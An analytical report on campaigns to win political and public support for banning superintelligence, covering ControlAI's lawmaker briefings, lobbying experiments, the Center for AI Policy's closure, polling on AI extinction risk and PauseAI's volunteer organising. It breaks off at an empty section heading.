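ControlAI models its work on a sales funnel, in which many people start and few reach the end. Staff contact a politician, arrange a meeting, explain the extinction risk and ask for a signature on the campaign statement. They then encourage signatories to speak out publicly, and help the keenest start a debate or propose a law. Each step has a metric, so a manager can ask a recent graduate to improve one.

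ControlAI counts a speech, article or interview as a public declaration only if its staff had already briefed the politician and the politician explicitly mentioned extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. These rules keep staff on one subject. ControlAI regards time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure.

In early 2026 ControlAI reported over 300 meetings with lawmakers. In Britain it had about 110 supporters and 21 public declarations, and half the politicians it briefed had gone on to sign. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliament held several hearings on AI risks. In the United States, with roughly one person, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and over 90 congressional offices in five months. Its website *Superintelligent AI* later gave a total of more than 400 lawmakers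 in four countries, with over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives the fullest count of British signatories. Of the 125 lawmakers who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three ControlAI employees did the outreach. lgonza and a co-author belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

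The one-in-two success rate (48.5%) covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting and did not already support the campaign, so it leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. There were a little over 160 meetings. If each was with a different politician, briefings would account for about 80 of the 125 signatures, and the rest would have come from people who signed without a meeting or already supported the campaign.

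Recruitment also seems to have slowed. The number of UK lawmakers backing the statement passed 100 in December 2025, after a year's work, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The next 25 took five months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as more than 125 at the end of July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. ControlAI may have moved on from this statement to campaigning for a ban. The American figures are puzzling too, because lgonza repeats the totals of 18 members and 90 offices but gives the period as about nine months.

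Even so, few British campaigns have recruited politicians this fast. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, signed up 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI recruited them about twice as fast. It won over about 46 MPs in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 in a year, but it had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and a cause that most voters already supported.

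The later steps have led to debates, a proposed amendment and a bill, but no change in government policy. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the second by asking about an international moratorium, thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March Alex Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Despite the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, the government said Sobel's September bill, which ControlAI wrote, was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

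| Step | What the politician does | British result |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Attends a meeting | Over 160 meetings by May 2026 |
| Campaign statement | Joins a public list of supporters | 125 by May 2026 |
| Public declaration | Speaks or writes about extinction risk | 21 by early 2026 |
| Emergency shutdown amendment | Co-sponsors it | 11 MPs in March 2026 |
| Letter on the ban bill | Asks the prime minister to support it | Over 70 in September 2026 |
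| Law | Votes it through | None |

It is hard to know how much of this ControlAI caused. In the first Lords debate, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prohibit it. The peer described a lifelong interest in the subject and had first spoken about it as a hereditary peer in their 20s (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A briefing might have prompted the speech, but it is very unlikely to be why the peer was concerned.

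### Whether lawmakers simply do not know

ControlAI thinks the main obstacle is that politicians have not heard about the danger. Its staff say most of the lawmakers they meet have never had anyone explain extinction risk to them and have never heard of the 2023 open statement on it. They blame experts who worry in private but speak vaguely in public. As an example, they cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom a senator asked whether his old remark about a threat to humanity's "continued existence" had really been about jobs. Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

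Awareness is meant to lead to a treaty by putting pressure on governments, which rarely take bold positions unprompted. Ministers and officials respond to colleagues, legislators, news and voters, so ControlAI tries to reach all of these groups and uses advertising to reach the public. It insists that people hear about extinction in particular because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and it expects a government that only vaguely dislikes AI to settle for a half-measure.

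The signatures partly support this account. If half of the unconvinced politicians who attend a meeting will sign afterwards, many of them probably lacked information. But signing commits them to very little. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and company heads, praises specialised AI, and adds that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. Its request is that Britain keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign it without opposing the party. lgonza classes it as a demanding request, which seems an overstatement.

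Many of the signatories also risked little by signing. About half of those at Westminster were peers, who never face voters, and the 70 who supported the ban included 15 former ministers. A serving minister would have had to contradict the government to sign. ControlAI's supporters have not yet faced a test as hard as the one the People's Pledge faced in October 2011, when 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum.

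In the United States, supporting a ban can bring personal attacks. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presented Sanders's bill as a British import and stressed that Jaan Tallinn, who funds ControlAI, was also an early investor in Anthropic. It repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted the bill, although the *TIME* report it quoted as proof said only that ControlAI had "consulted on" it. A Republican who voted for the bill could expect the same accusation in a primary.

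September 2026 was a good test of ControlAI's theory that ignorance is the main obstacle to government action. Miotti wrote that Coxon's resignation had woken lawmakers around the world up to the threat. If the theory was right, governments should then have become much more willing to act, but within days the British government turned down the ban. Ministers already knew the argument, since one had answered Lord Hunt in January. Ignorance seems to explain why few politicians had taken a position before they were briefed, but not why ministers who understand the proposal reject it.

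ControlAI also has little contact with those ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one.

Pressure from ordinary MPs can still get a government to act, as Friends of the Earth showed with its Big Ask campaign for a climate law. The campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion, which is easy for an MP to do, and the government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign began. But around 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign. ControlAI's supporters send letters too, but in Britain they have sent far fewer than the Big Ask's supporters did.

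### What experiments on lobbying have found

ControlAI's figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show how many politicians would have signed anyway. Political scientists have run experiments with comparison groups on getting a meeting and on what a briefing achieves.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes an experiment run in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed the offices of 191 House members of one party who had not cosponsored the bill, asking each to meet about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The email called the supporters "active political donors" in 64 randomly chosen offices and "concerned constituents" in the other 127. It did not suggest that they had donated to the member being contacted.

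Offices agreed to meetings at similar rates under either wording, 51.6% for donors and 56.7% for constituents. But donors met more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5% of donor offices and 2.4% of constituent offices. For senior staff of any kind, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. The first of these gaps is based on only eight donor offices and three constituent offices, although a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether access wins support, because only nine members later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups.

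Donors may not get the same advantage outside Congress. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public-records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors received better treatment. But a clerk can answer a records request without taking up a politician's time, so this does not contradict the result from Congress.

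For a group like ControlAI, getting a meeting with a congressional office looks fairly easy, but reaching the member looks much harder. ControlAI has reached 18 members of Congress and more than 90 offices, which is respectable given that difficulty. CREDO's organisers gave up after two emails, so a persistent professional should do better than they did. ControlAI believes $50 million a year would pay for about 18 advocates in Washington, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It is less sure how often those meetings would be with the members themselves rather than their staff.

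The evidence on whether meetings win lawmakers' support is discouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, which is the closest to ControlAI's method, a disabled veteran with good connections in a Southern legislature met its members face to face about bills to help veterans. He met randomly chosen members and discussed four randomly chosen bills out of sixteen with each. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills assigned to these briefings, compared with 16.3% in the control group. When one of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings, the figure was 26.7%.

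Those raw percentages exaggerate the difference between the two messengers, because the staffer happened to get two especially popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated that the veteran lowered support by 1.2 percentage points and the staffer raised it by 4. The margins of error, based on their standard errors, are about four points for the veteran and six for the staffer, so both results could be due to chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of lobbyists and trust neutral staff. An earlier experiment in the same legislature supports the claim about staff, but this one is weak evidence for it.

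In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists sent about 200 legislators in a Northern state a research sheet or economic forecasts on college funding and asked for a supportive tweet. Hardly any legislators tweeted, and those who received the material were no more likely to do so than the rest. Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grose and colleagues that raised public support from legislators by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took a legislator's staffer out to dinner.

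These lobbyists were promoting finished proposals on familiar subjects. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators are choosing which problems to take up and what a bill should contain. ControlAI works mostly at that stage, on a danger that many politicians have never considered, so its briefings may well do more than the veteran's did. Its success rate cannot prove this, though. In the veterans experiment, members supported about one bill in six without any briefing, so a lobbyist who counted only his own meetings would have overestimated their effect.

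### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) took a similar approach in Washington and closed in 2025 when its money ran out. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. It promoted a model law that would have required licences for frontier developers and independent audits, changed liability rules, and given the government emergency powers. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. A former employee who wrote about the closure admitted that CAIP did not really know what effect its work had.

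The former employee blamed CAIP's own mistakes first. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. It then had to reorganise. Staff disagreed about what CAIP should be doing, and two members of the founding team left early.

On this account, funders also preferred research. A bad research grant usually just wastes money, while clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. Some funders also feared that a weak group would take up time lawmakers might have given to a better one. The former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, and that the field had at least three governance researchers for every advocate. The big funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists. These are rough estimates, based largely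 on published grants, by someone who wanted donors to give more to advocacy.

CAIP's own mistakes probably mattered more than the preference for research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had supported CAIP, and several other advocacy groups in Washington found enough money to continue. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee also gave more weight to the internal problems than before. But the preference for research left CAIP with few other potential donors, and its status as a 501(c)(4) made that worse.

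CAIP's experience partly supports ControlAI's view of what lawmakers lack. CAIP's director guessed that an average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. By late 2026, bills in Congress included licences, audits, liability and emergency powers, much as CAIP had proposed. CAIP's meetings may have helped, but the rogue AI incidents of that summer are a more obvious cause.

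### Whether warnings start a race

Some critics think briefing governments could make the danger worse. Elon Musk's early emails show that he was worried about AI, which led him to help found OpenAI, now one of the leaders of the AI race. Anthropic's founders were worried too. On this view, AI increases the power of whoever has it, so warning people who want power about superintelligence will make them want to have it. A politician who learns that AI could overpower a state may decide that their own state should get it first. Governments have limited nuclear weapons, but only after building them.

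ControlAI replies that the founders did what they would have done anyway, since Altman's career was starting companies and Amodei's was AI research. In a democratic government, many people share the decisions and have to answer to one another and to voters. ControlAI expects this to favour caution if enough of them understand the risk. It also argues, much as Miotti does about China, that nobody would gain by getting superintelligence first.

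The evidence on legislators so far favours ControlAI. The politicians it briefed in Britain have asked for binding regulation, emergency shutdown powers and a ban, none of which would speed up development.

There are milder signs of what the critics fear. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has helped lead the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". When the Lords discussed a moratorium in January, a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Neither was calling for a race to superintelligence, but politicians can accept that AI is dangerous and still conclude that their country needs more of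 it.

ControlAI's argument about institutions is weaker where a few people can decide in private. ControlAI also hopes to brief national security officials in the American executive branch, and a defence agency could begin a secret programme without asking most of Congress. A warning probably reveals less than it did when OpenAI was founded, since the companies are already racing and the Hugging Face attack showed every government what AI agents can do. Briefing legislators therefore seems unlikely to start a race, but briefing defence officials carries more of the risk that the critics describe.

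## Warning the public

Ministers who ignore a briefing may still listen to voters, so campaigners also warn the public through open statements, books, advertisements and online videos. In 2026 polls, many Americans said AI could wipe out humanity, but few of them considered it one of the country's most important issues.

### From a view to a vote

Officials have little reason to respond to a warning until people see it, remember it, believe it and then care enough about the issue for it to affect how they vote and what they talk about. Political scientists call this effect the issue's salience.

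Most people who see ControlAI's warnings don't go on to contact a lawmaker. By early 2026 its material had appeared on screens about 200 million times, and the group had 180,000 email subscribers, roughly one for every 1,100 views. About 2% of subscribers, or some 3,600 people, contact a lawmaker when the group asks them to.

An early obstacle is that few people think of AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes in the next century, without suggesting any. About 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% nuclear weapons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters agreed when a pollster read them a sentence in July 2023 calling AI extinction risk a global priority. The countries and questions differ, but people clearly agree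 with a warning much more readily than they think of it themselves.

It is also uncertain whether a change in public opinion would change policy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, cites research on nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The essay argues that this holds mainly for issues that get little public attention, where lobbyists face little opposition, and that money matters less once an issue starts to decide elections. If so, campaigners gain little when people agree with them but don't care enough for the issue to affect their vote.

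### Open statements and a book

An expert statement can get worldwide news coverage for very little money. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the sentence that the pollster read out, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The three company heads made it remarkable, because they were warning about their own products. According to ControlAI, nobody has since persuaded the heads of all the top companies to sign anything as candid.

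The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported the work. The 2023 sentence had named a danger but proposed no remedy. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 prominent signatories on the first day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* gave a total of 32,214 soon afterward, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000.

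The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates. They came from both sides of American politics, and included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Mowshowitz thought that any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years, which may have made the statement easier to sign.

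Statements like these tend to produce a burst of news coverage that then fades. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at internet searches after the 2023 statement and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

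A book has room for the whole argument, but it reaches only people who choose to read it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and Soares spoke about it at Harvard in March 2026. He and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the talk. The 89 people who answered both times estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

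There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree. The audience was also unusually receptive, since 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement before Soares spoke. Talks like this probably do more to strengthen existing supporters' views than to reach the wider public. They also can't be tied to a new book very often, since, as ControlAI notes, nobody can publish one every week.

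### What $16 million of advertising buys

A campaign can repeat an advertisement for as long as it has money. ControlAI says that with a budget of $50 million a year it could spend about $16 million on advertising space. YouTube charges an average of roughly $9 per thousand views, so the money would buy about 1.8 billion views. Prices vary from about $3 to $23, so the number of views could be between 0.7 billion and 5.3 billion.

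ControlAI assumes the average person must see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. The table divides the views first among all American adults (about 267 million, by ControlAI's figures) and then among a tenth of them.

| Price per thousand views | Total views | Views each, all adults | Views each, a tenth of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 20 | 200 |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 6.7 | 67 |
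| $23 | 0.7 billion | 2.6 | 26 |

At the average price, a national campaign would buy just under the minimum number of views per person for a single message. ControlAI has at least two messages, that superintelligence could cause extinction and that governments should prohibit it, so each person would need 14 to 20 views. The campaign could afford that nationwide only at the lowest price. At any of these prices, it could afford enough views if it targeted only a tenth of adults.

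Even this is optimistic about how well people would remember the advertisement. A view counts whenever the advertisement appears on a screen, whether or not anyone is paying attention. The rule of 7 to 10 comes from selling products, and a warning about superintelligence is less familiar than an advertisement for a new drink, so people may need to see it more often. Larger campaigns may also get fewer views for the money. In ControlAI's worst case, thirty times the spending would buy only four times the views.

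### Paying for minutes of video

Online videos can hold people's attention for much longer. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Chen and Abramovitch, 2025) compared channels by the "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" they produced per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch calculated viewer-minutes by multiplying a video's views by its length and by the average share of it that people watched. They then weighted the result by the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveyed its message, and how well that message matched the aims of AI safety.

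Suppose 100,000 people watch an average of 10 minutes of a video that cost $10,000 to make. That is a million viewer-minutes, or 100 per dollar. If each of the three weights is one half, the score falls to 12.5. The weights are matters of judgement, and they can change a channel's score as much as its audience figures do.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimates a yield of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, apparently before any weighting. At $9 per thousand views, a dollar of advertising buys 111 views. That is about 56 minutes if every viewer watches a 30-second advertisement to the end, less than half as much. But advertisers have more control over who sees their message than video creators do.

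Mox was promoting paid fellowships for video makers when it gave this figure, and Chen's organisation, Manifund, helps fund AI safety videos, so both had reasons to like the result. The unit also doesn't measure whether viewers changed their minds or did anything afterwards, so a channel that entertained people who were already convinced could score very well.

| Form | Reach | How easily a campaign can repeat it |
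|---|---|---|
| Expert statement | Wide news coverage for a short time | Hard, because famous signatories are the news |
| Book | People willing to follow a long argument | Hard, though authors can keep giving talks |
| Advertising | 0.7 to 5.3 billion short views for $16 million | Easy while the money lasts |
| Online video | About 120 viewer-minutes per dollar | Fairly easy, but it depends on finding good presenters |

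### Worried voters with other priorities

Polls show that many people are concerned. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico earlier that month, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

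These answers reveal little about people's priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about both extinction risk and priorities. Of all voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but still ranked other issues higher.

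That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. Believing the warning made hardly any difference to how important people thought the issue was. On these rounded figures, about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think this could change quickly if the danger became visible in people's lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis. Their poll ended in early June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

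Support for particular policies also depends on how pollsters ask. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely voters favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

Campaigners can overstate such findings. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 5% of Americans supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts everyone who did not choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race. The poll's more relevant figure is the 64% who wanted no superintelligence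 until scientists agreed it was safe.

Support for stopping superintelligence does not extend to stopping all AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of 2,051 adults preferred to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the United States had to compete with China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence therefore have to explain how it differs from the AI people already use.

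### Which warnings move people

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines warning of catastrophe from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the harm AI already does (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Participants were randomly assigned to read either these headlines or others describing AI's present harms or benefits. The result is evidence against some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Hoes also said, in a summary quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, that people consistently gave priority to present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

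So extinction warnings probably do not crowd out other concerns, but they may still be a poor way to get people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn from a pool of 18. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

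People don't always know what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate advertisements on 350,000 Facebook users. People had said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages, but urgent messages that told them what to do worked better.

A British experiment came closer to measuring action, and warnings about extinction still did badly. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scores only show how the harms compare, so they are not the percentages of readers who acted. By the end of the experiment, more than a quarter of all participants had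 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Both studies came before the Hugging Face attack, which gave campaigners a real event to describe. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberals and conservatives before and after details of the attack emerged. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July 2026, the script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, it described the attack, which most participants had not heard about. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), catastrophic risk then stopped sounding like fearmongering.

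Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the attack may not fully explain the result. But the result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of extinction messages, because the danger no longer seemed so remote from experience. Announcing an earlier date may not have the same effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Americans were told that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late one.

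Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. A campaign for those measures may not need to mention extinction, but there is more reason to mention it when campaigning for a ban, because supporters have to accept giving up a technology that might bring large benefits.

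### How long the effect lasts

Most of these studies measured people's views immediately, but King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which expert commentary on AI's social effects still influenced participants' opinions days later, even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs.

Much less of the effect remains after several months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people who had discussed various issues with a human persuader or an AI system. After five to ten months, the humans' effect was no longer detectable, and about 14% of the AI's original effect remained. The conversations were not about extinction, but an advertisement is usually a much weaker experience than a conversation with someone trying to persuade you, so its effect could easily fade faster. A campaign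 to influence an election or a vote in Congress would have to keep repeating its message until the vote, which favours advertising and regular videos over a single statement.

### Whether repeated alarms cost credibility

Each year without a catastrophe could make the next warning easier to dismiss, especially if campaigners always describe the threat as imminent.

Three years of prominent warnings do not seem to have reduced the public's concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

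Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023 and are now much less worried, which is a problem because a safety bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate. The polls do not show whether the warnings caused this change. Conservatives may have distrusted the people giving the warnings, as Engagious found with the heads of AI companies. But in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that a message about AI's environmental damage increased support for regulation almost regardless of who delivered it.

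One set of figures does suggest fatigue. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years in surveys by the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and his colleagues wrote that such concern had held steady at around 60% in several polls, including Seismic's own. Even if concern did fall, the cause could have been people getting used to chatbots rather than fatigue.

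Warnings that give dates are the most exposed to this problem. If what Coxon warned about doesn't happen in 2027 or 2028, opponents will quote the warning for a long time. Campaigners can limit the damage by presenting early dates as possibilities and by relying more on events that have already happened, such as the Hugging Face attack.

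## Constituents, volunteers and protest

Politicians have more reason to notice people who raise AI themselves, by writing, visiting an office or marching, than people who only answer a poll. Volunteer groups such as PauseAI try to get people who are worried about AI to do these things. Experiments show that messages from voters can change how state legislators vote. The largest American protests seem to have shifted elections, but protests about AI are still tiny by comparison.

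### Why agreement may not be enough

PauseAI wants a treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. It thinks politicians already hear good arguments about extinction but have little reason to act on them, because hardly any voters raise the issue. Supporting a pause means opposing a growing industry from which their own government may be seeking investment. PauseAI cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

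The British government refused a ban in September, which fits PauseAI's explanation better than ControlAI's view that politicians mainly lack information. But governments can also act without public pressure, as the Trump administration did in June when it made Anthropic suspend its best models. PauseAI accepts this and replies that another official can undo such an overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international pause would cost companies and governments so much that only organised voters could sustain it.

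PauseAI aims to build a visible body of concerned voters in several countries before some shocking event makes a pause politically possible, because it thinks there would be no time to do so afterwards. It does not expect to win a treaty alone. It leaves policy drafting to other groups and relies on scientists to persuade elites.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. By mid-2026 it had thousands of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries, and had operated on less than $600,000 in total. ControlAI wants $50 million for a single year, more than 80 times that amount.

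A small paid team under Maxime Fournes, who previously worked in deep learning, now runs PauseAI's global organisation. National chapters plan their own activities but must accept the same mission, public positions and code of conduct. The global team can take the PauseAI name away from a chapter that breaks these rules. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to new cities to help local groups with their first event, and the national chapter tries to keep a group going if its leader leaves.

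PauseAI has run a campaign across 12 national groups and held its Brussels conference at the European Parliament. Its British chapter got 60 politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *TIME* covered the letter and established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that Google would otherwise have refused.

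PauseAI is short of money. In mid-2026 it had enough to last until October, and it then heard of a donation that would add about two months. *One year of PauseAI UK* put the British chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year, with funding only until the end of June. Fournes says he is more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He said this while raising funds, and PauseAI has never had to manage growth on that scale.

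PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity with its own leadership, separate from PauseAI. Its main priority is getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in members' home districts. This matters because PauseAI itself does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build nearly all frontier models. A PauseAI supporter guessed that a treaty was three times as likely if American politicians started it as if Australian ones did, though he said he had no evidence for the number.

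Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, publicly argues that it is wrong to work for an AI company. Some people in AI safety value that bluntness, while others say her criticism of individuals is too personal and makes it hard to work with her organisation. PauseAI US and PauseAI have nearly the same name, so either one can gain or lose support because of what the other does.

### Two volunteers in Australia

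A maths teacher with no political connections began writing to Australian politicians in early 2025 and later helped to found PauseAI Australia. He thought that 50 well-connected people would do the job much better, but that nobody like that was doing it in Australia. He has since met several politicians and believes he is slowly changing how some of them think about extinction. He first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%, and he still puts it well below 50%.

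Another volunteer, who works in IT, spent about six hours on his first email to a politician. It got him a meeting with a staffer, who began by saying that frontier AI was not the MP's area and that the office could do nothing about it. The staffer added that no constituent had ever mentioned AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, since surveys showed that most Australians were worried about AI, but he later concluded that worried people do not write to their MPs.

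New volunteers now get sample emails and can bring someone experienced to their first meeting. An MP offered a meeting in response to a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania, and the teacher attended in the volunteer's place.

These stories support PauseAI's claim that politicians hear little from voters about AI, and they suggest that meetings are easy to get. They provide much less evidence about results. Neither volunteer describes a politician who changed a vote, and the chapter is still working out how to track which of its activities work.

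About half the people who join PauseAI in Australia care more about other problems with AI than about extinction, so organisers keep steering conversations back to extinction. PauseAI does not always keep the focus there in other countries. One man who marched in London in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction.

### Forty thousand letters

ControlAI does the same kind of work on a larger scale, mostly by email. According to its funding plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), 30,000 supporters have sent lawmakers more than 200,000 messages. That averages nearly seven each, but an American who answers a single appeal can easily send three, one to each senator and one to their representative.

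With $50 million a year, ControlAI expects to have 2 million supporters on its list within twelve months. If 2% of them still answered each appeal, 40,000 people would each send their representative a message, an average of about 92 per House district. At the list's early-2026 size of 180,000, the same response rate would produce about eight per district, even if every subscriber were American.

The forecast requires the list to grow elevenfold and the new subscribers to be not much less committed than the old ones. ControlAI assumes only that the response rate will not fall by a factor of ten. If it did, each district would get about nine messages. ControlAI would rather concentrate on a few states, which makes sense. Without that drop in the response rate, if all 2 million subscribers lived in 100 districts, each representative would hear from 400 people per appeal.

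British experience suggests that emails alone win few public commitments. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign its statement, which is at least 1,000 emails per signature. By contrast, about half of ControlAI's meetings with undecided politicians led to a signature. But emails take far less effort than meetings, and some probably helped ControlAI get the meetings.

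### Whether voters change votes

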